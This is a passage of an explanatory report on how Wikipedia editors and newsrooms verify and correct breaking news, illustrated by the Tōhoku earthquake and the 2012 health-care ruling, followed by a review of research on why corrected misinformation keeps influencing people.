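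Wikipedia's medical rule favors reviews over individual studies, which is nearly the opposite of what newspapers do. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found that newspapers hardly ever cover meta-analyses, which pool the results of individual studies. If initial findings fail as often as that research suggests, an encyclopedia that waits for reviews will avoid many false claims. But it may also leave out a sound new study for years, and in January 2020 there was hardly any research on the new coronavirus to review.

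### Recentism: when a true claim gets too much space

The breaking-news rules concern whether a claim is true. Wikipedia's editors use "recentism" for a different fault, giving recent events too much space. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, editors filled the article on New Orleans with day-by-day facts about the storm. Even if all the facts were correct, the article was a poor account of a city with a long history. Wikipedia's essay on recentism explains that editors solved the problem by moving the material to an article on the hurricane's effects.

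The essay suggests a ten-year test, which asks whether an addition will still seem relevant in ten or twenty years. In 2020, editors might have found it natural to write more about that year's American presidential election than about the one in 2000, but a reader in 2040 will probably want similar detail on both.

The ten-year test cannot show whether a claim is true. A false report that a president has died would pass, because such a death would matter for decades, while an accurate report of a minor airport delay would fail. An AI system that combined truth and importance into one score could therefore reject a true claim because it was trivial, or accept a false one because it sounded important.

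Recentism also arises because recent sources are easier to reach online, a problem that affects anything built from web pages. According to the essay, editors are more likely to cite a 2010 story on the CNN or BBC website than a 1970 issue of the *Thai Post*, regardless of which is more reliable.

Some editors defend recentism as a useful first draft. In 2004, editors followed a sexual assault trial on the Pacific island of Pitcairn day by day. After it ended, later editors could put the events in perspective while keeping the chronology. Early articles also preserve links to news pages, so web archives can copy the pages before they disappear. Critics reply that a cluttered first draft may make the finished article worse. The Pitcairn article gives them some support, since it still had a cleanup notice in March 2016.

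Editors still have the same disagreement over whether an event needs its own article. Wikimedia Aotearoa New Zealand's *Recentism* (2025) describes a November 2025 discussion in which some New Zealand editors wanted an article on a measles outbreak, while others preferred one on the whole history of measles in the country. Editors could prefer the broader article without doubting that the outbreak was real. Under Wikipedia's *Notability (events)* guideline, editors look for lasting consequences or continued coverage, but on the first day of an event they can only predict whether there will be either.

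### What happens in the first hours

*Hot off the Wiki* (Keegan, Gergle and Contractor, 2011) describes how Wikipedia covered the earthquake that struck off the Tōhoku region of Japan at 05:46 UTC on 11 March 2011. The Japanese Wikipedia had an article 11 minutes later and the English one after 32 minutes, with citations to the US Geological Survey and a tsunami warning service. An editor soon nominated the English article for the site's front page. At least 12 people reviewed the nomination before it succeeded at 07:58, and in those 90 minutes 82 editors made 220 revisions to the article. *The New York Times* filed its first full story at 07:35, although news agencies had reported the earthquake within minutes.

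Other articles have started more slowly. *Covering breaking news on Wikipedia* (2012) quotes Keegan's finding that the first edits come within two to three hours of an event.

The editors who start a breaking news article are often not the ones who keep working on it. Keegan's study of seven articles on mass shootings, reported by The Daily Dot, found that less experienced editors shaped the first few hours, while those who had worked on several such articles typically arrived late. A small group then writes most of the article. A dissertation, summarised by its author in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2015), examined the article about the 2014 police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. It found that ten people made 58% of the edits and contributed more than two thirds of the text, while over half of the contributors made a single edit.

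The number of editors on an article overstates how thoroughly it has been checked. If hundreds of people read the same few news stories, they can catch a miscopied figure, but they will all miss an error the stories share.

One way editors can limit the damage while facts are changing is to place a notice at the top of the article. A copy of the notice on Koha Wiki, a site for users of the library software Koha, warns that "initial news reports may be unreliable". The instructions there reserve it for extraordinary occasions when perhaps a hundred or more people edit an article in one day. A related notice, *Template:Current related*, normally stays up for a day or two, according to Koha Wiki.

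Administrators can also protect a page so that only some accounts can edit it, usually those more than four days old with more than ten edits. Protection stops many vandals but also excludes newcomers who may have correct information.

To keep casualty figures consistent across articles during the Tōhoku disaster, a Wikipedia administrator put the number of deaths on a separate page, with citations to Japan's National Police Agency. Other articles displayed whatever number that page contained. Fifty-seven people revised the page 208 times. A correction there reached every article that used the figure, but an error would have spread just as fast.

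### Keegan's larger studies

In *Staying in the Loop*, Keegan, Gergle and Contractor compared 229 Wikipedia articles on airline accidents to see whether news articles develop differently from others. Editors started 76 of them within 96 hours of the accident. The researchers turned each article's history into a network by linking every editor who saved a new version to the editor who saved the previous one. The network contains many loops if editors keep returning, but forms a chain if each person edits only once.

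Articles started soon after an accident had more tightly connected networks on three of the four measures, even after the researchers controlled for the number of editors. On average, 55.8% of the edits to the 76 news articles came in their first week. The networks then loosened and came to resemble those of articles on older accidents. About a quarter of the edits came more than six months after the article began.

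A second part of the study covered 1.03 million revisions by 158,384 users to 3,233 articles on disasters, catastrophes and conflicts. Although only 1,538 of these articles were about breaking news, pairs of editors who met on more than one article mostly did so on breaking news, which suggests that Wikipedia has something like an informal news desk. The evidence is mixed, though. In a second paper, *Hot Off the Wiki*, Keegan, Gergle and Contractor (2013) used articles on what they describe as over 3,000 breaking-news events. They found less sign that earlier ways of organising re-formed on breaking articles than on others. They did confirm that breaking articles become well-connected collaborations faster, and concluded that early contributors play a crucial role.

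*A Quantitative Portrait of Wikipedia's High-Tempo Collaborations during the 2020 Coronavirus Pandemic* (Keegan and Tan, 2020) covers 4,238 articles connected with the pandemic, which 134,337 people had revised a total of 973,940 times. On 25 January 2020, editors revised the main article 861 times, or about once every 100 seconds. Many of those edits were tiny, probably because two people who edit at the same time can block each other's changes.

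Established editors again took over from the founders. The accounts that edited the main article averaged less than 2,000 days old before February and about 3,000 days old from March onwards. But 2,000 days is about five and a half years, so the founders may not have been beginners. Editors who had worked on the sampled articles before 2020 did most of the later maintenance.

To see how much of the early text survived, Keegan and Tan also compared the words in each weekly version of the three central articles with those in the latest version, on a scale where 1 means the words appear in identical proportions. The scores were already above 0.9 before April, while images and links kept changing. This suggests that the first editors' framing can last for weeks at least. But the measure can't show whether particular errors lasted, because it ignores word order and very common words. Changing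 "the virus does spread between people" to "the virus does not spread between people" might not affect the score.

### Speed is easier to measure than accuracy

None of these studies measured how often the articles were wrong. *Staying in the Loop* and the Tōhoku study left out changes in content. Keegan and Tan call the quality of Wikipedia's news collaborations "reliably excellent", but they base this on earlier work and cannot confirm it with their own data.

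The Ferguson study counted references per kilobyte of text because accuracy was considered too difficult to judge. This density rose during both periods studied, which shows that editors were adding sources. It does not show that the sources were right, because a citation raises the density equally whether the claim it supports is true or false.

The speed of editing does not show how quickly errors disappear. At the January peak, an average version of the pandemic article lasted only a few minutes, but the next editor might have fixed a comma and left a false sentence in place. To measure correction times, researchers would have to compare individual claims from early versions with later official findings and trace when each false one disappeared. They could do this because Wikipedia keeps every version.

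### Is there a deadline?

Editors who favour waiting often say that Wikipedia has no deadline, so nobody needs to repeat a rumour today if a confirmed account will be available next week. Wikipedia's *Let the dust settle* asks editors to consider whether a source is stable as well as reliable. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, an editor made a similar case in The Signpost (2012), comparing Wikipedia's articles to Dave Cullen's book on the Columbine shooting, which debunked the story that the killers had been bullied by athletes. An encyclopedia article lasts longer than a blog update, so its writers have a duty to get it right.

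Most readers do not wait for an article to be corrected, and many will never return to see the better version. The main article on the Tōhoku earthquake had more than 533,700 page views on the day it struck. The main pandemic article passed a million views a day for several days in March 2020, and at that rate an error that stays for one hour appears in about 42,000 page views.

Waiting can also leave fewer people to make corrections. By about 23 March 2011, activity on the main Tōhoku article had fallen to a few dozen editors and revisions a day. The related articles had multiplied, so fewer people were watching more pages. Readers can also come back after editing has slowed, as they did with the Ferguson article. Almost half a million people visited it in one day in November 2014, when a grand jury decided not to indict the police officer, but it averaged only 7.21 edits an hour in that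 period, compared with 18.57 in August.

The size of the audience does not settle the dispute, because a larger audience increases the harm from both false statements and missing ones. It does undermine the idea that later corrections make early errors harmless. If an article gets 900,000 views in its first week and 100,000 over the following year, but becomes accurate only after that first week, nine tenths of its views come too early. The sensible compromise is to decide claim by claim. Editors can report at once that an earthquake has happened, attribute the death toll to the police and leave out the cause of a fire until investigators have found it.

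### Which rules could a machine apply?

A program could apply parts of most of these rules, but few of them completely.

| Rule | What a program could check | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Count an agency story once | Credit lines and matching text | Whether separately written reports share an origin |
| Avoid preprints and personal websites | Where the document appeared | Whether the author is an established expert |
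| Prefer reviews for medical claims | The type of publication | Whether the review covers this exact claim |
| Wait before adding details | The time since the event | Which facts are safe to report now |
| Remove poorly sourced claims about living people | Whether there is a citation | Whether the claim is contentious and the source poor |
| Apply the ten-year test | Very little | What will seem relevant later |

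The warning notice is among the easiest measures to automate, because a program can count how many people edited an article that day or detect sudden activity on several articles at once. Van Hooland and Summers (2013), in *MJ no more*, combined such simultaneous spikes with plausibility checks on social networks to detect breaking news. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, now offers a machine-readable breaking-news flag, which a later section describes. A spike shows that something may have happened, but not which of the competing accounts is true, because a hoax can also attract many editors.

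Judging importance is much harder to automate, partly because people disagree about it. On the day of the Sandy Hook shooting, one editor posted the news on Wikipedia's front page and another removed it within ten minutes. Editors updated and reposted it after 4,800 words of debate, all within two hours, according to The Wikipedian's *All the News That's Fit to Post, Part 3*. They decided not to post the 2014 Fort Hood shooting, and one objection was that such events had become too common. The Wikipedia essay *News policy abuse*, which opposes using the rules to keep out news, objects that the guideline on events draws no firm line and so cannot settle such arguments.

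A language model could attempt the judgments in the table's last column, but its decisions would be only as good as its ability to weigh sources. The rule on living people is a promising place to accept that risk. If a program removes too much, the article is incomplete only for a while, because Wikipedia keeps every old version and an editor can restore a good sentence in seconds.

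## How do newsrooms check first reports and correct mistakes?

Wikipedia's editors can leave a claim out until journalists have checked it, but journalists have to do the checking themselves, often while competitors are racing to publish first. Some of the most detailed rules come from news agencies, which supply stories to other outlets. The Associated Press' *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) puts the agency's audience at more than half the world's population on any given day, so an error in one story can appear in many places at once.

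### From a tip to a published claim

Suppose a caller tells a reporter that the head of a large bank has resigned. The reporter first looks for someone with direct knowledge. Under Reuters' *Standards & Values*, the best source on an event is generally a Reuters journalist or camera that was there, and a named source is usually better than an unnamed one because named people take responsibility for what they say. No reporter saw the banker resign, so the best sources are the banker, a board member or the bank itself. If the bank issues a press release, Associated Press (AP) staff must still judge whether it is credible, add information from other sources and credit the release.

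The Associated Press has stricter rules when the only person willing to talk wants to stay anonymous. Its reporters may use that person only for information, not opinion or speculation. The information must be vital to the story, unavailable any other way, and something the person is in a position to know directly. A manager must learn the source's identity and approve the material. The reporter then normally holds the story while looking for a second source, and the published version explains why the first one asked for anonymity.

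AP and Reuters sometimes accept a single anonymous source. AP does so in rare cases, when an authoritative figure gives information so detailed "that there is no question of its accuracy". Reuters does so in exceptional cases, for credible information from a trusted source with direct knowledge, and requires special authorisation. AP's emphasis on detail is questionable, since a false account can be detailed too. Thomas Germain, for example, set his imaginary hot dog contest in South Dakota. The source's authority probably matters more. Reuters also tells its journalists to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. Motive matters because, as Laplace argued, a witness who has bet on number 79 in a draw is more likely to announce it falsely.

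Newsrooms also tell readers who made a claim, a practice called attribution. The Associated Press (AP) attributes any disputable fact that its own staff did not witness, gather or confirm, according to its *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*. AP considers "a source" too vague but accepts "a senior official in the British Foreign Office". Reuters journalists may not write "sources" when they have only one, since the plural would invite readers to count the same evidence twice.

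Photographs and videos from the public need separate checks. AP staff have to be certain that an image is accurate and unmanipulated, that it shows what people say it shows, and that the agency has the right to use it. PBS, the American public broadcaster, suggests checking the metadata, which is information the camera stores in the file, such as when the picture was taken. Metadata can help expose an old or altered image, but not a false claim about the person in it. After the 2016 Dallas shooting, for example, the error was in what news organisations said about an innocent man, not in the picture of him.

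Finally, the reporter gives anyone the story portrays negatively a reasonable time to respond, and tells readers what remains unknown. In the bank story, the reporter might write that the chief executive has resigned, according to two board members, and that neither would give a reason. Reuters also asks reporters pursuing a story on their own initiative to try to disprove it as well as prove it.

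The BBC's current guidelines, in force since 1 September 2025, place impartiality before accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. Reuters tells its staff that accuracy "always comes first". But the order of sections in a handbook is weak evidence of what editors do when they are busy, and the two aims rarely conflict over a claim as simple as a resignation.

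### What each kind of correction does to the record

Newsrooms can change a published story in several ways, which leave different traces. The table combines common newsroom usage with the Reuters corrections policy, which appears in the International Fact-Checking Network's *Criteria 6.5*.

| Form | When editors use it | What happens to the earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Update | New facts have arrived | A newer version follows or replaces it |
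| Refile (a Reuters term) | A small slip, such as a typo, changes nothing important | New text replaces it, with a line explaining the change |
| Clarification | Accurate wording has misled readers | It usually stays, with a note or clearer wording |
| Correction | A factual error changes the meaning or harms the story's credibility | New text replaces it, with a label and a line stating the error |
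| Retraction, or "kill" at an agency | The story is too flawed to correct | The agency deletes it and asks clients to remove it |

An embarrassed editor might prefer a milder label than "correction", so Reuters forbids using an update to overwrite a mistake, and AP forbids words such as "clarifies" or "minor edits" for a factual error. A mistake needs a correction rather than a refile if it changes the meaning. A dropped word normally needs only a refile, but Reuters requires a correction if the word is the "not" in "found not guilty".

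Reuters also tries to keep corrections visible. A corrected story keeps its old story number and replaces the faulty text on clients' screens. The next update gets a new number so that it cannot replace the correction. If a company or government office supplied the wrong information and has admitted it, editors add the word "official" to the headline to show that Reuters passed on someone else's mistake. An AI system that scores sources on their past accuracy would need to make the same distinction to avoid blaming the wrong source.

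A Reuters editing desk kills a story by publishing an advisory that gives the story's number, its publication time, the reason for withdrawal and whether a replacement will follow. The story disappears from the agency's own terminals at the same time. The online desk then removes every version from websites and contacts online customers, though Reuters can only ask them to delete their copies. AP similarly asks subscribers who used an erroneous story on a previous day to carry the correction.

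Associated Press' *Telling the Story* describes how the agency corrects errors in each medium. Staff overwrite a faulty online story and sometimes also publish a separate corrective story. They replace a faulty audio report where possible. They delete a faulty social media post, acknowledge the deletion and issue a corrected version where appropriate. Overwriting gives later readers the right facts but, unlike Wikipedia's page histories, does not preserve the old wording for them.

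Deletion can also destroy useful evidence. In July 2011, Reuters published a column by David Cay Johnston that misread documents from the media company News Corp. A reader soon posted a comment suggesting the mistake. The column stayed up for more than a day before an editor ordered a "kill", or withdrawal, and by then National Public Radio (NPR) had interviewed Johnston about it, according to The Baron's *Reuters changes kill rule after embarrassing error* (2011). NPR brought him back the next day to explain the mistake. Staff missed the comment partly because Reuters had posted two versions of the column, according to Poynter (2011). Reuters then changed its rule so that it could correct such columns without deleting them, which also preserves readers' comments.

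### The health-care ruling of June 2012

On 28 June 2012, the US Supreme Court upheld almost all of President Barack Obama's health-care law. CNN and Fox News, whose producers had the ruling, told viewers that the Court had struck down the law's central part, the individual mandate, which required people to have health insurance.

SCOTUSblog's *We're getting wildly differing assessments* reconstructs the morning second by second. Tom Goldstein, who wrote it, ran the blog's live coverage, and his account reflects well on him, but he interviewed the people involved and checked the timing against videos, emails and tweets.

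The government had defended the mandate mainly as a use of Congress's power to regulate commerce, and alternatively as a tax. The Court rejected the first argument and accepted the second. The opinions covered close to 200 pages, according to WGBH's *Tight court decision produces explosion of emotion* (2012), but a summary at the front gave both conclusions. The rejection appeared eight lines from the bottom of page 2, and the acceptance appeared two-thirds of the way down page 3.

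Both producers had open phone lines to their control rooms, and both reported what they had read on page 2 before they reached the passage on page 3. Fox's producer, asked to confirm that the Court had struck down the mandate, replied "100%". CNN's producer said correctly that the commerce argument had failed, then added that it "looks like" the Court had struck down the mandate. When the control room asked whether it could report that, he paused and said yes. Within a couple of seconds he read about the tax and said "Wait, wait", but CNN's reporter was already putting down her phone to go on air, and the web and social media teams were publishing.

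| Time in Washington | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:06:40 | The Chief Justice starts to announce the ruling and staff hand out copies |
| 10:07:32 | The news agency Bloomberg reports that the Court has upheld the law |
| 10:07:39 | A Fox banner calls the mandate unconstitutional |
| 10:07:44 | A CNN banner announces that the Court "kills" the mandate |
| 10:09:02 | Fox's Megyn Kelly tells viewers that, according to SCOTUSblog, the mandate survives as a tax |
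| 10:11:03 | CNN removes its banner |
| 10:13 | CNN removes the claim from its website's banner |
| 10:19 | CNN publishes a formal correction |

Fox's presenters challenged its error after a little over a minute, but the banner stayed up for at least three minutes. Fox never published a formal correction. CNN showed its first banner and a replacement making the same claim for a total of 3 minutes and 19 seconds, and issued a correction more than 11 minutes after the error.

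The producers approved a headline without reading the rest of the summary. They had the best possible source, the ruling itself, but reported their own inference from it as the Court's decision. "The Court has rejected the government's main argument" would have been true and newsworthy. A lawyer advising CBS made the same inference, kept reading and reversed himself 12 seconds later. The CBS correspondent beside him had not passed on his first answer.

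CNN and Fox also checked their reports against the wrong evidence. Executives at each network saw the other's banner and took it as confirmation, but people at both networks had stopped reading at the same sentence, so their agreement added little support. Meanwhile, Bloomberg, Reuters, AP and Dow Jones had all reported that the law survived. AP's editors saw CNN's banner before they published but trusted their own reporter.

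The Court's website failed under the traffic, so most people couldn't see the ruling. The Huffington Post's social media team repeated CNN's claim without naming CNN. Obama saw the banners on television and waited several minutes before his lawyer told him he had won. Someone at CNN later edited its live blog entry by changing only "struck down" to "upheld", so it then read that the Court had upheld part of the law by ruling that the insurance requirement "violates the Constitution".

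### How often newspapers err, and how often they correct

Millions of people were waiting for the health-care ruling, so somebody was bound to notice the error, but most newspaper mistakes concern things few readers could check. In 1936, Mitchell Charnley clipped 1,000 articles from three local newspapers and asked the people cited in them to look for errors. Researchers have used his method ever since.

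Scott Maier, a former reporter who teaches journalism at the University of Oregon, published the largest such survey in 2005. He checked 4,800 articles from 14 American newspapers and got 3,287 replies. The people who replied found errors in 61% of the stories, according to a table that Jonathan Stray reprints. That figure includes "subjective" errors, such as a correct fact in a misleading context. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012) report in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* that 48% of the stories had hard factual errors. Misquotations were the most common, in 21% of stories, and 3.4% got a name wrong.

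In 2008, the same team sent news sources questionnaires about 1,000 articles from five regional newspapers in Switzerland and 1,000 from five in Italy. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60% of the 504 stories they reviewed, and Italian sources in 52% of 154. Only 15% of the Italian questionnaires were returned, so the Italian figure is a rough indication at best.

In 2007, Maier published a study of what newspapers did about their errors. He surveyed 3,600 people, and the about 69% who responded identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, according to Slate. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of those stories, less than 2%. No newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

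Newspapers can't correct mistakes they don't know about, and only about one source in ten had reported an error. Maier explains in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that some sources thought a correction would do little good and others feared reprisal. Newspapers corrected only four (3%) of the 130 stories whose sources said they had reported an error. Most American editors and reporters nevertheless believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error, but fewer than half of US adults say that journalists admit their mistakes at least some of the time, according to Trusting News.

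The harm is probably smaller than the error rates suggest. Many of the mistakes were too minor to need a correction, and Maier's correction study relied on sources to identify errors, although people can misremember what they told a reporter. In an Irish survey that Porlezza and colleagues describe, only 3.4% of 134 sources rated the errors they found as serious. However, the high rates are not due only to sources' complaints, because the Irish researchers also checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29 of them.

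Newspapers correct so few errors that the lack of a correction is almost no evidence that a story is accurate, just as a lack of coverage of a refutation is almost no evidence that a study has held up. In Maier's sample, about 49% of stories contained a factual error. Learning that a newspaper had not corrected a particular story would lower the probability that the story contained an error only to 48.6%.

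The number of corrections is also a poor measure of a publisher's accuracy. After NPR adopted a vigorous policy on finding and fixing mistakes, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. The increase presumably came from the new policy rather than from less accurate reporting. A system that lowered a source's rating for every correction would favour publishers that hide their errors.

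These surveys are old and mostly cover local newspapers, so their rates may not hold for today's news websites or live coverage. Maier noted that nobody had properly tested the popular claim that online readers get mistakes fixed faster.

### How many readers see the correction?

None of these surveys tracked whether readers who saw an error also saw its correction, but Maier's figures suggest an upper limit. If newspapers corrected fewer than 2% of their flawed stories, and the corrected stories had audiences of average size, fewer than 2% of the readers of flawed stories could have seen a correction. The real share was presumably much lower, because print newspapers ran corrections on a later day, often in a separate box.

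Online, editors can put the correction in the story itself. Tom Haines, who teaches journalism at the University of New Hampshire, told the Concord Monitor (2025) that a quick fix means "most people are seeing the correct information". This holds if editors catch the error before most readers arrive, but earlier readers may never return to the story, as with Wikipedia. The American Press Institute therefore recommends giving a correction similar prominence and promotion to the original.

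Coverage of the 2012 ruling provides a little direct evidence that clear labels matter. CNN's presenters expressed doubts within minutes, but several dozen commenters on SCOTUSblog kept citing CNN for the claim that the mandate was dead, and none of them mentioned any uncertainty at CNN until the formal correction at 10:19. These commenters weren't typical viewers, but they were following the story closely, so casual viewers may have missed the doubts too. People may keep relying on an error even after they see it corrected, as the next section explains.

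### Publish now or wait?

Reuters tells its journalists that it is "better to be late than wrong". This is sound advice for reporting a banker's resignation, but during a flood people can die if a warning comes late. Rumours also spread whether or not journalists publish anything.

Mathew Ingram, whom Maier quotes, argues that news is a process, so journalists can publish something short and then update and correct it. Maier's own findings weaken this argument, because it works only if newsrooms make the corrections. Publishing before checking can also spread false reports, as when news outlets covering Hurricane Katrina in 2005 published groundless stories of rapes, robberies and drownings in New Orleans, with some of the false information coming from the city's mayor and police chief, according to the News Literacy Project's *Breaking news reports can be hit or miss, because accuracy takes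 time*.

Like Wikipedia's editors, newsrooms can publish a more limited claim and name its source. At 10:09 on the morning of the ruling, *The New York Times* ran the banner "Supreme Court Rules on Health Care Law", which was true whichever side had won. In a flood, a station could report that the fire department has seen water coming over a levee and that its own reporters have not yet confirmed this. Nearby residents would then know enough to leave. Similarly, when a rumour moves financial markets, Reuters journalists explain why prices are moving while they try to verify or disprove the rumour. They should publish before doing either only in exceptional circumstances.

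Attribution does not make a claim true. A reporter in New Orleans could have accurately written "The police chief says there have been robberies at the shelter" and still spread a false story. Qualifications also have to appear where people will notice and copy them. CNN's reporter said on air that her team was still going through the ruling, but the banner, the tweets and the email alert didn't mention this. A later section covers what happens to attribution when AI models rewrite a story.

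### What a reporter can do that a chatbot cannot

A reporter can call a witness, ask how they know, and then call someone else who was there. A chatbot that answers in seconds has to rely on what other people have already written. An AI agent with phone or email access could ask questions too, but it would have to wait for replies, and a frightened witness might not want to talk to it.

The closest newsroom parallel to a chatbot's position is AP's handling of another outlet's story based on anonymous sources. AP staff must try to get the information on the record or at least confirm it through their own reporting. If they use the story, they credit the outlet and repeat its description of the source. A chatbot can easily credit the outlet, but it usually can't do the reporting. It also can't learn who "a senior official" is, whereas an AP manager must do so for the agency's own stories.

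Maier reports that error rates fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and when newsrooms hold people accountable for mistakes. An AI system can recheck its work with little effort if it has a reliable source to check against. Its developers would have to be accountable for its mistakes. They can measure its errors, but they may never hear about most of them if users complain as rarely as Maier's sources did.

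On the morning of the ruling, an AI system with a copy of the summary could have read all of it in seconds. It could also have noticed that four news agencies contradicted the two networks. But the Court did not email the ruling until 10:29, and until then a system outside the building could only have compared reports from people who had a copy.

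## Why do people go on relying on information after it is corrected?

Newspapers formally correct very few of their errors, and even readers who see a correction may go on reasoning as if the original claim were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. People who show it usually remember the correction.

### The warehouse fire

The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, using a story adapted from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Students read a series of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse, one to a page, without turning back. The fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. A police investigator then passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Later messages mention thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Near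 the end, the investigator corrects the earlier reports and says the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that it was empty.

After an unrelated ten-minute task, the students answered ten questions about facts in the messages and ten that required inferences, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" The last two questions were about whether they had noticed any corrections or contradictions.

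*Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992), an early report on this work, gives results for 64 students. Those who read the correction near the end gave an average of 3.5 answers consistent with the false claim that paint and gas had been stored carelessly, compared with 1.3 in the control group, even though all of them recalled the correction. Students who read the correction immediately after the false claim did no better, averaging 4.0 such answers.

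Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers, who divided points among possible answers. Those who had read the false claim and its correction gave 21.7 of 60 points to answers involving paint and gas, and the control group gave 15.8. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the original. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 1.29, so the replication is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. The control group's score shows that oily smoke and explosions suggest paint and gas even to people who have never heard of the cylinders.

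### A gap in the story

The oldest explanation is that readers build an account of what happened and why. If a correction removes the paint and gas, nothing left in the account explains the explosions, so readers go on relying on the corrected cause.

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, tested this in two ways. In one version of the story, the paint and gas were in a shop across the street, where they could not have fed the fire. Most students who read this version remembered the paint and gas, but they gave only 1.13 answers based on them on average, compared with 3.40 from students who read that the materials were in the closet and then read the correction. Remembering the words was therefore not enough to produce the effect.

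The other test gave some students a new cause. After the correction, they read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums.

| What the students read | Answers based on paint and gas | Answers based on arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, with no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a plain correction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
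| An empty closet from the start, then signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The plain correction had almost no effect, while the correction with a replacement cause brought students close to those who had never read the false claim. But students given the replacement cause still mentioned the paint or gas in their writing 3.25 times on average without adding that it wasn't there, compared with 0.29 times for students who had never read that it was in the closet.

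### A failure to retrieve the correction

A competing explanation is that people remember both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. This would explain why the effect is stronger for more familiar claims. The students' excellent recall of the correction is weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems, because the questionnaire asked them about corrections, and answering that question is easier than thinking of the correction unprompted while explaining an explosion.

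Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They gave 435 people in the United Kingdom a news report about dead fish in a river. One source blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence of this. Each source was either a journalist who had been accurate in the past or a blogger who had been misleading. Half the participants learned which kind of source it was before reading its statement, and the others learned this only after reading the statement and answering questions about the situation. All of them rated their agreement with the accusation after 45 minutes.

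A credible accuser increased agreement with the accusation and a credible corrector reduced it among people who knew the sources in advance, but neither had a detectable effect on people who learned the sources later. If people weighed the two statements only when they gave their ratings, learning the sources late should have affected their ratings too, so the result favours the view that readers settle on an account as they read. However, the accounts that Hey and colleagues measured explained only part of the corrector's influence. A gap in the story and a failure of memory can also both affect the same reader.

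### Reasonable distrust of the corrector

Both explanations treat continued influence as a mistake. Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020) argue in *The rational continued influence of misinformation* that it can be rational, because a correction also comes from a source that could be wrong.

Under Bayes' rule, a reader can still be influenced by a report after it is corrected without making an error. Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1:9, a probability of 10%. A report that is 20 times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false raises the odds to 20:9, or 69%. A correction that is 10 times as likely to appear when the claim is false as when it is true then lowers the odds to 2:9, or 18%. The probability would return to 10% only if the correction were as strong as the report.

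*Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* adds that readers should consider whether the two sources depend on each other. In the fire story, the same investigator sends both messages. A reader may trust him less once he has contradicted himself, which weakens his correction as well as his original claim.

Distrust of this kind probably explains only part of the effect. In the experiments reported in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, many participants accepted the assumptions that would justify continued reliance, but very few could carry out the full calculation. The late-disclosure result is also hard to reconcile with careful reasoning, because learning that an accusation came from a misleading blogger should make someone believe it less, whether they find out before or after reading the accusation.

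### How much influence remains?

Four results from meta-analyses seem to conflict, largely because they involve two different comparisons. A correction effect compares people who read a correction with people who read only the false claim. A persistence effect compares people who read a correction with people who never read the claim. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given*, corrections often succeed on the first comparison but fall short on the second.

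In *Debunking* (2017), Chan, Jones and colleagues found that corrections had very large effects, between 1.14 and 1.33 standard deviations. According to the review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, they also found that the misinformation still had a large effect after it was corrected. Both can be true if the false claims had changed beliefs a great deal and the corrections undid only part of the change.

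*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found much less persistence. The remaining effect was a correlation of −0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations, and barely reached statistical significance.

Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis of misinformation about science covered 205 effects and 60,861 participants. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero, and they concluded that attempts at debunking were on average unsuccessful. They later corrected some coding mistakes, which changed the average to 0.11 across 245 effects but did not change their conclusion.

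### The 2025 dispute

Chan and Albarracín calculated that average by counting correction effects as positive and persistence effects as negative, then pooling them. Suppose people's belief in a claim starts at 20 on a scale of 100, rises to 60 when they read it and falls to 40 after a correction. The correction effect is +20, the persistence effect counts as −20, and the average is zero even though the correction reversed half the increase in belief. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who hopes to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

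Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the same journal as the meta-analysis. They estimated that 35% of the papers they checked had cited the meta-analysis as evidence that correcting science misinformation has little or no effect.

Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered that they had pooled the effects deliberately, to test whether the effect of corrections outweighs the persistence of misinformation. On their measure, zero means the two are equal. Only 28% of the experiments reported both effects, so pooling let them use far more of the data. They also found signs of publication bias in opposite directions, with weak correction effects apparently missing from one set of results and weak persistence effects from the other. When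 they estimated the correction effect separately, it was 0.39, which they called significant but small.

Butler and colleagues make the stronger case about the headline. Most readers would take "not successful" to mean that beliefs did not change, and the same data show that they did. The pooled figure also depends on how many studies of each kind there are. Simmons's reanalysis found 0.48 for correction and 0.39 for persistence. With equal numbers of each kind of study, the average would fall to about 0.05 even though every correction worked just as well. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results from the original data and code, but that does not show whether the pooling made sense.

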